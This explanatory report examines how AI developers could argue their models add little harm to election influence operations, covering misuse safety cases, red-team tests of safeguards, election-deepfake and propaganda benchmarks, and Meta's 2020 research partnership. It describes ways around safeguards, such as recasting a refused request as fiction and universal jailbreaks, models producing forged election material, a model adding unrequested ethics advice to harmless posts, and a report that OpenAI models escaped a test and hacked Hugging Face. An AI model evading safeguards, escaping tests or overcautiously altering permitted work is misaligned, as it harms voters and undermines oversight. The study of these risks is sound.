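Operators move between models. In October 2025 OpenAI linked the people behind "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted in 2024, to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for malware and phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages). Their operators had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a rival model, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they did.

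The A2Z case shows that banned operators can find another developer. It doesn't show how long the move took or whether they produced as much afterwards. Developers are also more likely to learn about operators who reappear than about those who give up.

The Stop News operators returned to ChatGPT after their ban, which suggests that a rival's model would not have served them as well. But new accounts may have been so easy to open that the risk of a second ban hardly mattered. The operators also used other companies' tools to make their videos, but using several models for different jobs doesn't show that one could replace another. If a video needs both a script and footage, losing the tool that makes either one can stop it.

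OpenAI argued something similar to the replacement argument about some of the hackers it banned, writing that it had found no evidence that its models gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public resources. But it also reported that the phishing group mainly wanted to work more efficiently, with fewer language mistakes and faster coding. A group that writes messages twice as fast can send twice as many, even without new abilities.

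Small obstacles to switching models can make a developer's marginal contribution substantial. Suppose an operation using one developer's model causes the loss of 90 votes. Without that model, the operator has an 80% chance of finding a replacement, which would be 90% as effective. The expected loss is then 90 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 votes, so the developer's marginal contribution is about 25 votes. To show that its contribution is below one vote, the developer would have to show that the two percentages multiply to at least about 99%.

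Those percentages also depend on what other developers do. If a developer shares details of banned accounts with its rivals, operators will find it harder to switch. The developer then has a weaker replacement argument, even though it has helped to reduce the harm.

Developers could use bans to measure how much switching to another model reduces a propaganda operation's output. A developer and a social media company could count the operation's posts and views for two months after a ban and compare them with those of similar operations that the developer banned later. If posts fell by 30% relative to the comparison group, about 30% of the operation's posts had probably depended on the developer's model. The social media company would have to leave the propaganda accounts online during the study, which would be hard to justify just before an election.

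## Can a developer argue from the model and its safeguards instead of from the harm?

Most of the evidence described so far becomes available only after people have used the model, and some of it only after an election. A developer deciding in March whether to release a model can't wait for the turnout figures in November, but it can test the model before release. If the model adds little to what a propagandist can already do, or if its safeguards stop nearly everyone who tries to misuse it, the developer can infer that the harm will be small.

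*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats arguments from the model and arguments from its safeguards as two kinds of safety case. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do the harm. Once a model has the skill, the developer needs a control safety case, in which it argues that safeguards keep people from misusing the model.

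A developer can no longer easily argue that its model is unable to persuade people. AI models have out-argued debating champions in experiments, and writing the dockworker's post took no rare skill. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on its safeguards.

### Three numbers in a chain

The inference from safeguards to harm is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that get through × added effect per success

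With invented numbers, 200 groups try to use the model for propaganda before an election and 10% of them get past the safeguards. Each of those costs a candidate 50 more votes than it would have without the model. The expected harm is then 1,000 votes. The developer can measure only some of this before release:

| Term | Where the number comes from | Status before release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Experts' judgement, past cases | Assumed |
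| Share that get through | Testers who attack the safeguards | Measured, for the tactics they try |
| Added effect per success | Persuasion experiments, plus guesses about the audience and the operator's alternatives | Mostly assumed |

If 2,000 groups try instead of 200, the harm is ten times as large, even though the safeguards work as well as the tests showed. The terms also affect each other. When somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, a larger share of attempts succeeds and more people try. If the success rate and the number of attempts both double, the expected harm rises to 4,000 votes.

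### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of such an argument. It describes a hypothetical developer that sells access to an AI assistant and worries about misuse by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for newly found weaknesses.

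First, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps towards the harm. The developer then pays a group of people, called a red team, to get past its safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each member of the red team that shows how many requests they had fulfilled over time.

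Banning the testers would keep interrupting the test. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

The next step turns time into risk. The assumption is that safeguards slow attackers down and that many attackers will give up before they succeed. The yearly risk is:

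R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the probability that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. The integral is the average probability of success across all attackers. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers who spend time evading them get less done.

In an invented case with 100 attempts a year, half the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90. The red team finds that attackers must spend one extra day evading the safeguards for every two days of work. An attacker therefore gets as far in 30 days as they would in 20 with an unprotected model, and as far in 90 days as they would in 60.

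| Situation | Success rate after 30 days | Success rate after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| Model without safeguards | 4% | 12% | 8 |
| Model with safeguards | 2% | 8% | 5 |

The model adds six successes a year without safeguards and three with them. The developer multiplies three by the damage per success and compares the result with its threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the developer doesn't release the model.

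Testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. The developer commits to bringing the risk back down within a month if tests show it approaching the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure, in which somebody finds a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards for any request). With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use what they learned.

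In this calculation, the red team's work provides only the extra time. Tests of the model's abilities help estimate success rates without safeguards. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest pessimistic numbers, though not so pessimistic that the developer keeps raising false alarms.

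Writing the guesses down lets a critic change one and see how the estimate changes. For example, if the critic expects 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the estimated number of successes the model adds rises from three to 30.

### What would have to change for an election

The method starts with a list of harmful requests, and for elections that list would have to include innocent-looking requests, such as one for the dockworker's post. If the model refuses, the operator can say that the post is for a novel and try again. This adds only a few seconds, so the calculated risk is nearly the same as for a model with no safeguards.

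Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to compile a representative list of tasks when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless ones, because somebody who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. This could work for malicious software, but in politics the tasks closest to harmless ones are ordinary speeches, leaflets and complaints about the government, which a model ought to help with. A developer could pass the test only by refusing to serve candidates and campaigners.

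Safeguards against propaganda, and the tests of those safeguards, therefore have to cover whole accounts. The red team would run mock operations, and the developer would count how many posts the team obtained from each account before it was banned. If an operator wants 2,000 posts and gets 400 from each account, they need five accounts and have to replace a banned account four times. If each replacement takes one day, the safeguards add four days to a campaign that may last for months.

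The attackers are different too. A novice working alone may give up, but the operators in OpenAI's reports often seem to be paid staff, and the Stop News group came back after its ban. Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects the risk only by saving attackers time, but a chatbot can improve an influence operation's French.

Clymer and colleagues' model treats an attempt as a success or a failure, but a half-finished influence operation may do half the damage. The developer could replace the probability of success with the number of votes lost after a given time, but it would have to guess how that number changes over time. Some election harms also take almost no time. Writing a notice with a false closing time for the polls takes one request, and Clymer and colleagues say their kind of argument is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

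A month is also too long to spend fixing a weakness that somebody publishes ten days before polling day. The developer would have to respond within hours during a campaign, or make its safeguards stricter beforehand.

The approach works better for requests that rarely have an innocent purpose, such as a realistic government memo reporting election fraud that never happened, or a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race. A developer can list such requests, measure how long testers take to get the model to fulfill them, and fix the weaknesses they find. A safety case limited to forged documents and impersonation seems feasible, although it would leave out most of the port city operation.

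### What outside testers found

The Brennan Center tested some of these requests from February to August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers first put false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting to six chatbots, using questions based on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six rejected the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

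The details were less reliable. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

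*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research institute ISD, similarly found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. However, Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the claims, and Gemini to 18%.

The safeguards did much worse when the Brennan Center's researchers asked for fakes. Every tool they tested produced some convincing false material, including a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots refused to write 100 prompts for making more, but Grok wrote them. A developer that reported only how its chatbot answers questions about election fraud would therefore leave out the more worrying evidence.

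Some of the failures came from differences between products. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a label that marked a fake memo as fictional, while a faster version removed it. In another case, one company's tool left the incriminating detail out of a picture and a second company's tool put it back. The first company could have missed this failure when testing only its own safeguard, because the share of attempts that get through depends partly on other companies' models.

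In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the tests on six image generators and found real improvement at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). Ahmed reports that ChatGPT now consistently responded with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. A safety case that relied on the April refusal would have been out of date before the election.

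These tests show that people can get forgeries out of the models, but not how much effort an ordinary operator would need. *InfoOps Bench* comes closer to measuring how often models comply. Each week, its software collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It extracts claims that would be harmful if widely believed, except those its fact-checks confirm as true. The researchers then ask 17 models to write posts supporting a sample of 50 claims. They use four prompts, ranging from a plain request to one that casts the model as a news influencer or a campaigner.

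A second AI model judges whether each reply keeps the claim, makes it worse or tones it down. A reply counts as compliance if it keeps the claim or makes it worse. To find out whether a model recognises propaganda or just avoids politics, the researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Some of the results from July 2026 were:

| Model | Complied with propaganda claims | Complied with harmless claims | Difference in percentage points |
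|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 29 |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 5 |

The last column is a better measure of a safeguard than the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest compliance rate, but it also added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as toning them down. Ministral 14B treated the two kinds of claim almost the same, and in 62% of its replies it made the propaganda worse, for example by inventing details. Some refusals were unrelated to safety. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with only 18% of requests to write about well-founded criticisms of China.

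The plain prompt worked more often than any disguised version, which suggests that many of the models had little protection for an operator to evade.

Even with a compliance rate of 9%, the model may stop fewer than 91% of operators, because an operator can ask again. If each request had an independent 9% chance of success, 20 requests would produce at least one usable post 85% of the time. Replies to the same claim are probably not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. Measuring it would take a red team that keeps trying, as in Clymer and colleagues' method. The judge also disagreed with human reviewers on about 8% of replies, which is large relative to a compliance rate of 9%.

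All the prompts were in English, and the researchers expect compliance to be higher in other languages. The benchmark also covers only claims, and the dockworker's post contains none, just a man saying that he no longer sees the point of voting.

### How companies and the EU treat the risk

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

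OpenAI's choice has some merit. A model's score on a persuasion test poorly predicts how many votes the model will change, and investigators at least look at what real operators do. But the company now depends on catching people who break its rules, and its case reports don't show how many it misses.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and set a "critical capability level" for it, the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with the model. Two months later, Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

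Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as "exploratory" in March, when it published another study of manipulation. Version 3.1 of the framework followed in April and kept manipulation among the misuse risks, alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The level concerns direct conversations between people and the model, so a model could stay below it and still write thousands of posts for an operator to publish elsewhere. Most of the known operations have used AI this way.

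The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is separate from the code on marking AI content, requires signatories to always assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

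For each of these risks, developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. They must also evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release. They may go ahead only if they determine the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and they must explain the decision to the EU's AI Office.

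The code doesn't specify how much manipulation is acceptable. Each developer proposes its own tiers and decides where its model falls. Basing the tiers on capabilities makes sense for weapons, because a model that can't help design one can't do much harm that way. It makes less sense for elections, because a model that isn't especially persuasive can still write a message that gives the wrong closing time for the polls.

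### Capability is not harm

The main objection to this approach is that a model's abilities can be a poor guide to the harm it does. A very persuasive model may change few votes if nobody reads what it writes. And no manipulation test would flag a model for writing the internal reports that the Dark Clark operators mainly wanted from ChatGPT. *InfoOps Bench* acknowledges that the objection applies to it too.

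Defenders of the approach can reply that no other evidence is available in time. A developer can't observe the harm from a model it hasn't released, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Waiting for proof of harm would mean treating every new model as safe until after it had harmed an election.

This is a good reason to use such tests when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't make them evidence that the harm stayed small afterwards. The tests are also better at showing that a safeguard is weak than that it is strong. A model that complies with 91% of propaganda requests clearly needs better protection, but a model that complies with 9% may still give a patient operator everything they want.

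Developers could make the argument easier to check by publishing their assumptions before an election. In the earlier example, 200 attempts and a 10% success rate imply 20 successful operations. Suppose planted test cases show that the developer's investigators catch one successful operation in five, and after the election they have found 12. The true number is then probably about 60, three times the forecast. Random samples of conversations could help show whether the developer had underestimated the number of attempts or the success rate. The forecast of 50 votes per operation would be much harder to check, because the developer has no records of who read the posts or whether they voted.

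## What happened when a platform opened its data to test its effect on democracy?

Outsiders can't check most of an AI developer's forecasts without its records. Social media researchers had the same problem for years because companies didn't share their data on what people saw in their feeds. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on its users. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer that wants outsiders to confirm that it does little harm.

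### Who controlled what

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and picked the 15 others. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers, and that Meta could not stop them from publishing a result. They also filed their analysis plans publicly before they had any data, so readers could tell if they had changed a plan to get a neater answer.

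Meta paid for the research, though the academics took no money for themselves. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who followed the project for three years as its official observer. He said that the academics never had the raw data on individual users, because they would have had to become temporary Meta employees to get it, but that they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

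Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test the effects of switching off existing features, but not invent new ones that might have made Facebook less polarising.

### What the experiments found

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the papers. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 agreed to answer surveys and share their activity. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see the newest posts first (a chronological feed) instead of posts picked by Facebook's algorithm. Others stopped seeing reshared posts, or saw fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics.

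*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to leave the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to leave for one week. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test that removed political ads from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram participants.

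| Change | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political attitudes and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Less time on the platform; on Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but much less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation or turnout |
| No reshared posts | Less political news and less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
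| Fewer like-minded sources | Their share of the feed fell from 54% to 36% | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Account deactivated | Less political activity online; on Facebook, less knowledge of the news | Polarisation and turnout barely changed |
| No political ads | Political ads removed for six weeks | No detectable change |

The changes to the feeds altered what people saw, but their attitudes did not change accordingly. In the experiment with like-minded sources, which covered 23,377 people, the average participant saw 143 posts a day from such sources in the control group and 92 in the treatment group. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that attitudes did not shift partly because politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook.

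These null results are much better than those of most studies, but they don't rule out effects large enough to matter in an election. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.12 standard deviations would be 3 points, about as much as a chatbot conversation moved support for Harris or Trump in the experiments described earlier.

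The deactivation study used official voting records and, as Iyer reports, ruled out effects on turnout above about 1.6 percentage points. In an electorate of 5 million, 1.6 points is 80,000 votes. The result is good evidence that Facebook wasn't keeping large numbers of Americans from voting, but a developer couldn't use a study of this precision to show that it had kept fewer than 1,000 people from voting.

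One result was awkward for Meta. People who left Facebook may have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump. The effect just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, but Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead researchers, called it "not tiny", Nieman Lab reported. The academics published it anyway, which suggests that Meta really couldn't veto their findings.

### How Meta used the results

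The first four papers came out in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to a growing body of research with little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation (dislike between supporters of rival parties). Wagner told Hendrix that he knew of nobody who claimed social media was the sole cause. *Science*, which published three of the papers, also objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right to object.

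Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. Some headlines were still favorable to the company, including one suggesting that maybe Facebook hadn't ruined politics.

Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before the other papers, and they had told Wagner that these experiments were the least likely to show large effects. The reason may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse and editors of leading journals like them. Wagner didn't claim to know whether it was. But even if a company can't block a paper it dislikes, it may still benefit if that paper appears two years after the more favourable ones.

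### Independence by permission

Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and accepted that the academics could not have done them without Meta. But he didn't want other companies to copy the arrangement. He wrote in a *Science* commentary that "independence by permission is not independent at all", Times Higher Education reported in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

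In one of Wagner's examples, the academics working on a paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data, and that another team in the project was already working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had warned him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

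Outsiders examining an AI developer would depend on its help at least as much. They might ask how many accounts the company banned for influence operations and get an honest answer, without learning that it had filed similar cases under "spam".

### The emergency changes

The most damaging criticism was that the paper on the chronological feed had left out 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta made to Facebook's algorithm around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the changes altered the experiment's control group, the people who kept the ordinary feed.

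Using a different set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. The original paper had reported that content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude from this that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

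By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could have widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds from 22% to 41%. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have had about 78 (59/0.76). The real correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period covered only part of the experiment.

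The original paper warned that another ranking system might have given different results, but that warning didn't mention that the system had changed during the study. In an editorial, *Science* acknowledged that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

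According to Iyer, a later paper from the same project found that views of large chains of reshared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, which the researchers attributed to the emergency measures. The ordinary feed may therefore have contained unusually little misinformation for even longer than Bagchi and colleagues assumed.

The experiment compared a chronological feed with a Facebook feed that was filtered more strictly than usual, though this doesn't show that Facebook was polarising people. An AI developer could create the same problem, deliberately or not, by tightening its filters before researchers take their sample and loosening them afterwards. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their study plans in advance. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes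 took effect or what each one did.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Even with a stable control group, these experiments could measure only the effect on one person whose feed changes while everyone else's stays the same. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that this can differ greatly from the effect on a society.

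In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message let users tell their friends that they had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. Other effects may cancel out as they spread, so researchers can't estimate the total by multiplying the individual result by five.

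In the deactivation study, people who left Facebook still had friends who used it and still read newspapers that reported on it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledged that removing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover.

Removing something may also fail to undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing a language app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Most of the Meta experiments similarly took something away from people who had used Facebook for years.

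An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment without the company's cooperation, by asking users to change a setting available to everyone. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If the researchers had tested only removing the algorithm, as Meta's partners did, they might have concluded that it had no influence.

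For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they conceded that the two effects might differ. They could only partly address long-term effects. If Facebook had slowly hardened people's views, one might expect new and long-time users to respond differently, and they found no sign of this. But even someone who had joined the year before had spent a decade among people who were already on Facebook, so it could have affected their views indirectly before they joined.

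Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend running longer studies, experimenting on whole clusters of connected people, and combining experiments with observation and simulation. Following these recommendations would be harder for an AI developer than for Facebook. Facebook can change the feed for everyone in a town, but stricter chatbot safeguards in the port city wouldn't affect an operator in another country who writes posts for the city's residents.

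### What EU law now requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaces some of that permission with legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. They must also take steps to reduce the risks. Researchers vetted by national regulators can demand internal data to study these risks. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

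Enforcement has been slow and has so far provided little evidence of how much harm a platform does. In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly handled the risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue check marks and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

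ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the EU designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, bringing the number of designated services to 28. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

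It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. An operator can ask for a post in a dockworker's voice without using search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If OpenAI disagrees, regulators or courts will have to decide.

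The DSA also gives researchers, including some at nonprofits, a right to data that is already publicly accessible. This right is very useful for studying social media, where posts are public, but less useful for studying chatbots, because their conversations are mostly private. To find evidence of misuse, researchers would need the stronger right to internal data. The research group AlgorithmWatch, for instance, is already using that stronger right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

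The same right could let one team request data from both ChatGPT and the social media platforms where its output ends up. That would be an advance, because the team could connect evidence of how people use ChatGPT with evidence of how its output spreads.

### What AI developers' usage data show

Some data on how people use chatbots are already available. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that lets analysts study conversations without reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that involve too few people, to avoid exposing anyone.

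Clio is good at showing what large numbers of people do with Claude. It is less suited to proving that misuse is rare, because the rule that protects a patient with an unusual illness can also hide an influence operation with five accounts. If the model labels the dockworker's post as "creative writing", the operation is hidden in a large, harmless group. Anthropic's safety staff can investigate the accounts behind a suspicious group, but outsiders see only the published summaries.

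WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations with ChatGPT's models. Researchers offered free access to the models through their own website to people who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Anyone can read and classify these conversations, so an outsider can check a claim about WildChat without asking OpenAI. But someone running a propaganda campaign has good reason to use a service that doesn't publish their conversations, so a low rate of propaganda in WildChat would be weak evidence of a low rate in ChatGPT.

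In November 2026 Bode and Groome reported that Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, had analyzed WildChat and a set of conversations with Grok. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political. In most of these, users asked for facts, such as the date of an election. In far fewer, they asked whom to vote for.

Bode and Groome consider this consistent with Pew's figure of 8%. But Pew's figure is a share of people, not of queries, and a few enthusiasts could produce a large share of the queries.

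The two figures give a rough idea of how much material a search for propaganda would have to cover. They don't measure misuse, since asking when the polls close is political but harmless. On a service with a billion conversations, 5% to 18% would be 50 million to 180 million. If one in 10,000 of those belonged to an influence operation, there would be 5,000 to 18,000 such conversations.

### What outsiders would need

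To check a developer's claim that misuse is low, outsiders would have to draw the sample themselves from all conversations, including those with business customers. They would also need the developer's definition of misuse and a dated record of changes to its models and filters. Meta's project also shows why they would need the right to publish without the developer's approval and to decide which results come out first.

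The hardest requirement to meet is giving researchers access to the conversations. Removing names doesn't make them anonymous, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses, and AI can identify some authors by style alone. Without receiving the conversations, researchers could send their own software to the developer, run it there, and take away only totals.

That protects users but weakens the evidence. Suppose the software scans 100,000 random conversations and flags 200. The researchers have permission to read those 200 and 1,000 of the rest, and they find no propaganda. By the rule of three, they can conclude from the 1,000 clean conversations only that propaganda makes up less than 0.3% of what the software didn't flag. If people had read all 100,000 without error and found none, the limit would have been a hundred times lower.

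Planting invented conversations to test the software would make up much of the difference without anyone having to read more private messages. If the software reliably catches 90% of realistic planted propaganda, the clean scan supports an upper limit of about 3.3 per 100,000.

Reading one message from each of 1,000 people intrudes less than reading a year of messages from each, but an investigator looking for an influence operation would want the whole year. A developer could let outsiders read full histories only for accounts that its software flags, with a judge or privacy regulator approving each request. Outsiders would still read some innocent people's conversations.

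Some conversations will be missing whatever the rules require, because users delete them and some business customers pay for services that keep no logs. The DSA also grants a right to internal data only for research on risks in the EU, so a researcher who wanted to study ChatGPT's role in the US midterms would still need OpenAI's permission.

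## Who should carry the burden when the share cannot be measured?

Suppose a candidate loses the regional election in the port city by 400 votes and sues the developer whose model wrote the dockworker's post. Neither side can show how many people the operation kept from voting, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose.

### Where the burden lies now

At present, a candidate harmed by election interference would carry the burden. Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them, but they normally have to trace a particular injury back to what the defendant did. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that victims may never learn that AI was involved. It also says tort law handles election interference badly, because the harm doesn't translate easily into physical injury or damaged property.

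California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives the largest developers some duties but leaves elections out. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law covers "catastrophic risks", in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. Lost votes are not injuries or property damage, and an influence operation that runs for months would probably not count as a single incident.

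One exception in the law resembles the replacement argument. It excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but a developer can't qualify by showing that another AI model provides the information.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost liability provisions before it passed.

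Pressure has since shifted toward stricter regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, California joined Connecticut and Virginia in adopting a framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

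Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that these audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its procedures without learning anything about lost votes. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

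The EU's new product liability rules come closer to reversing the burden. From 9 December 2026 they treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

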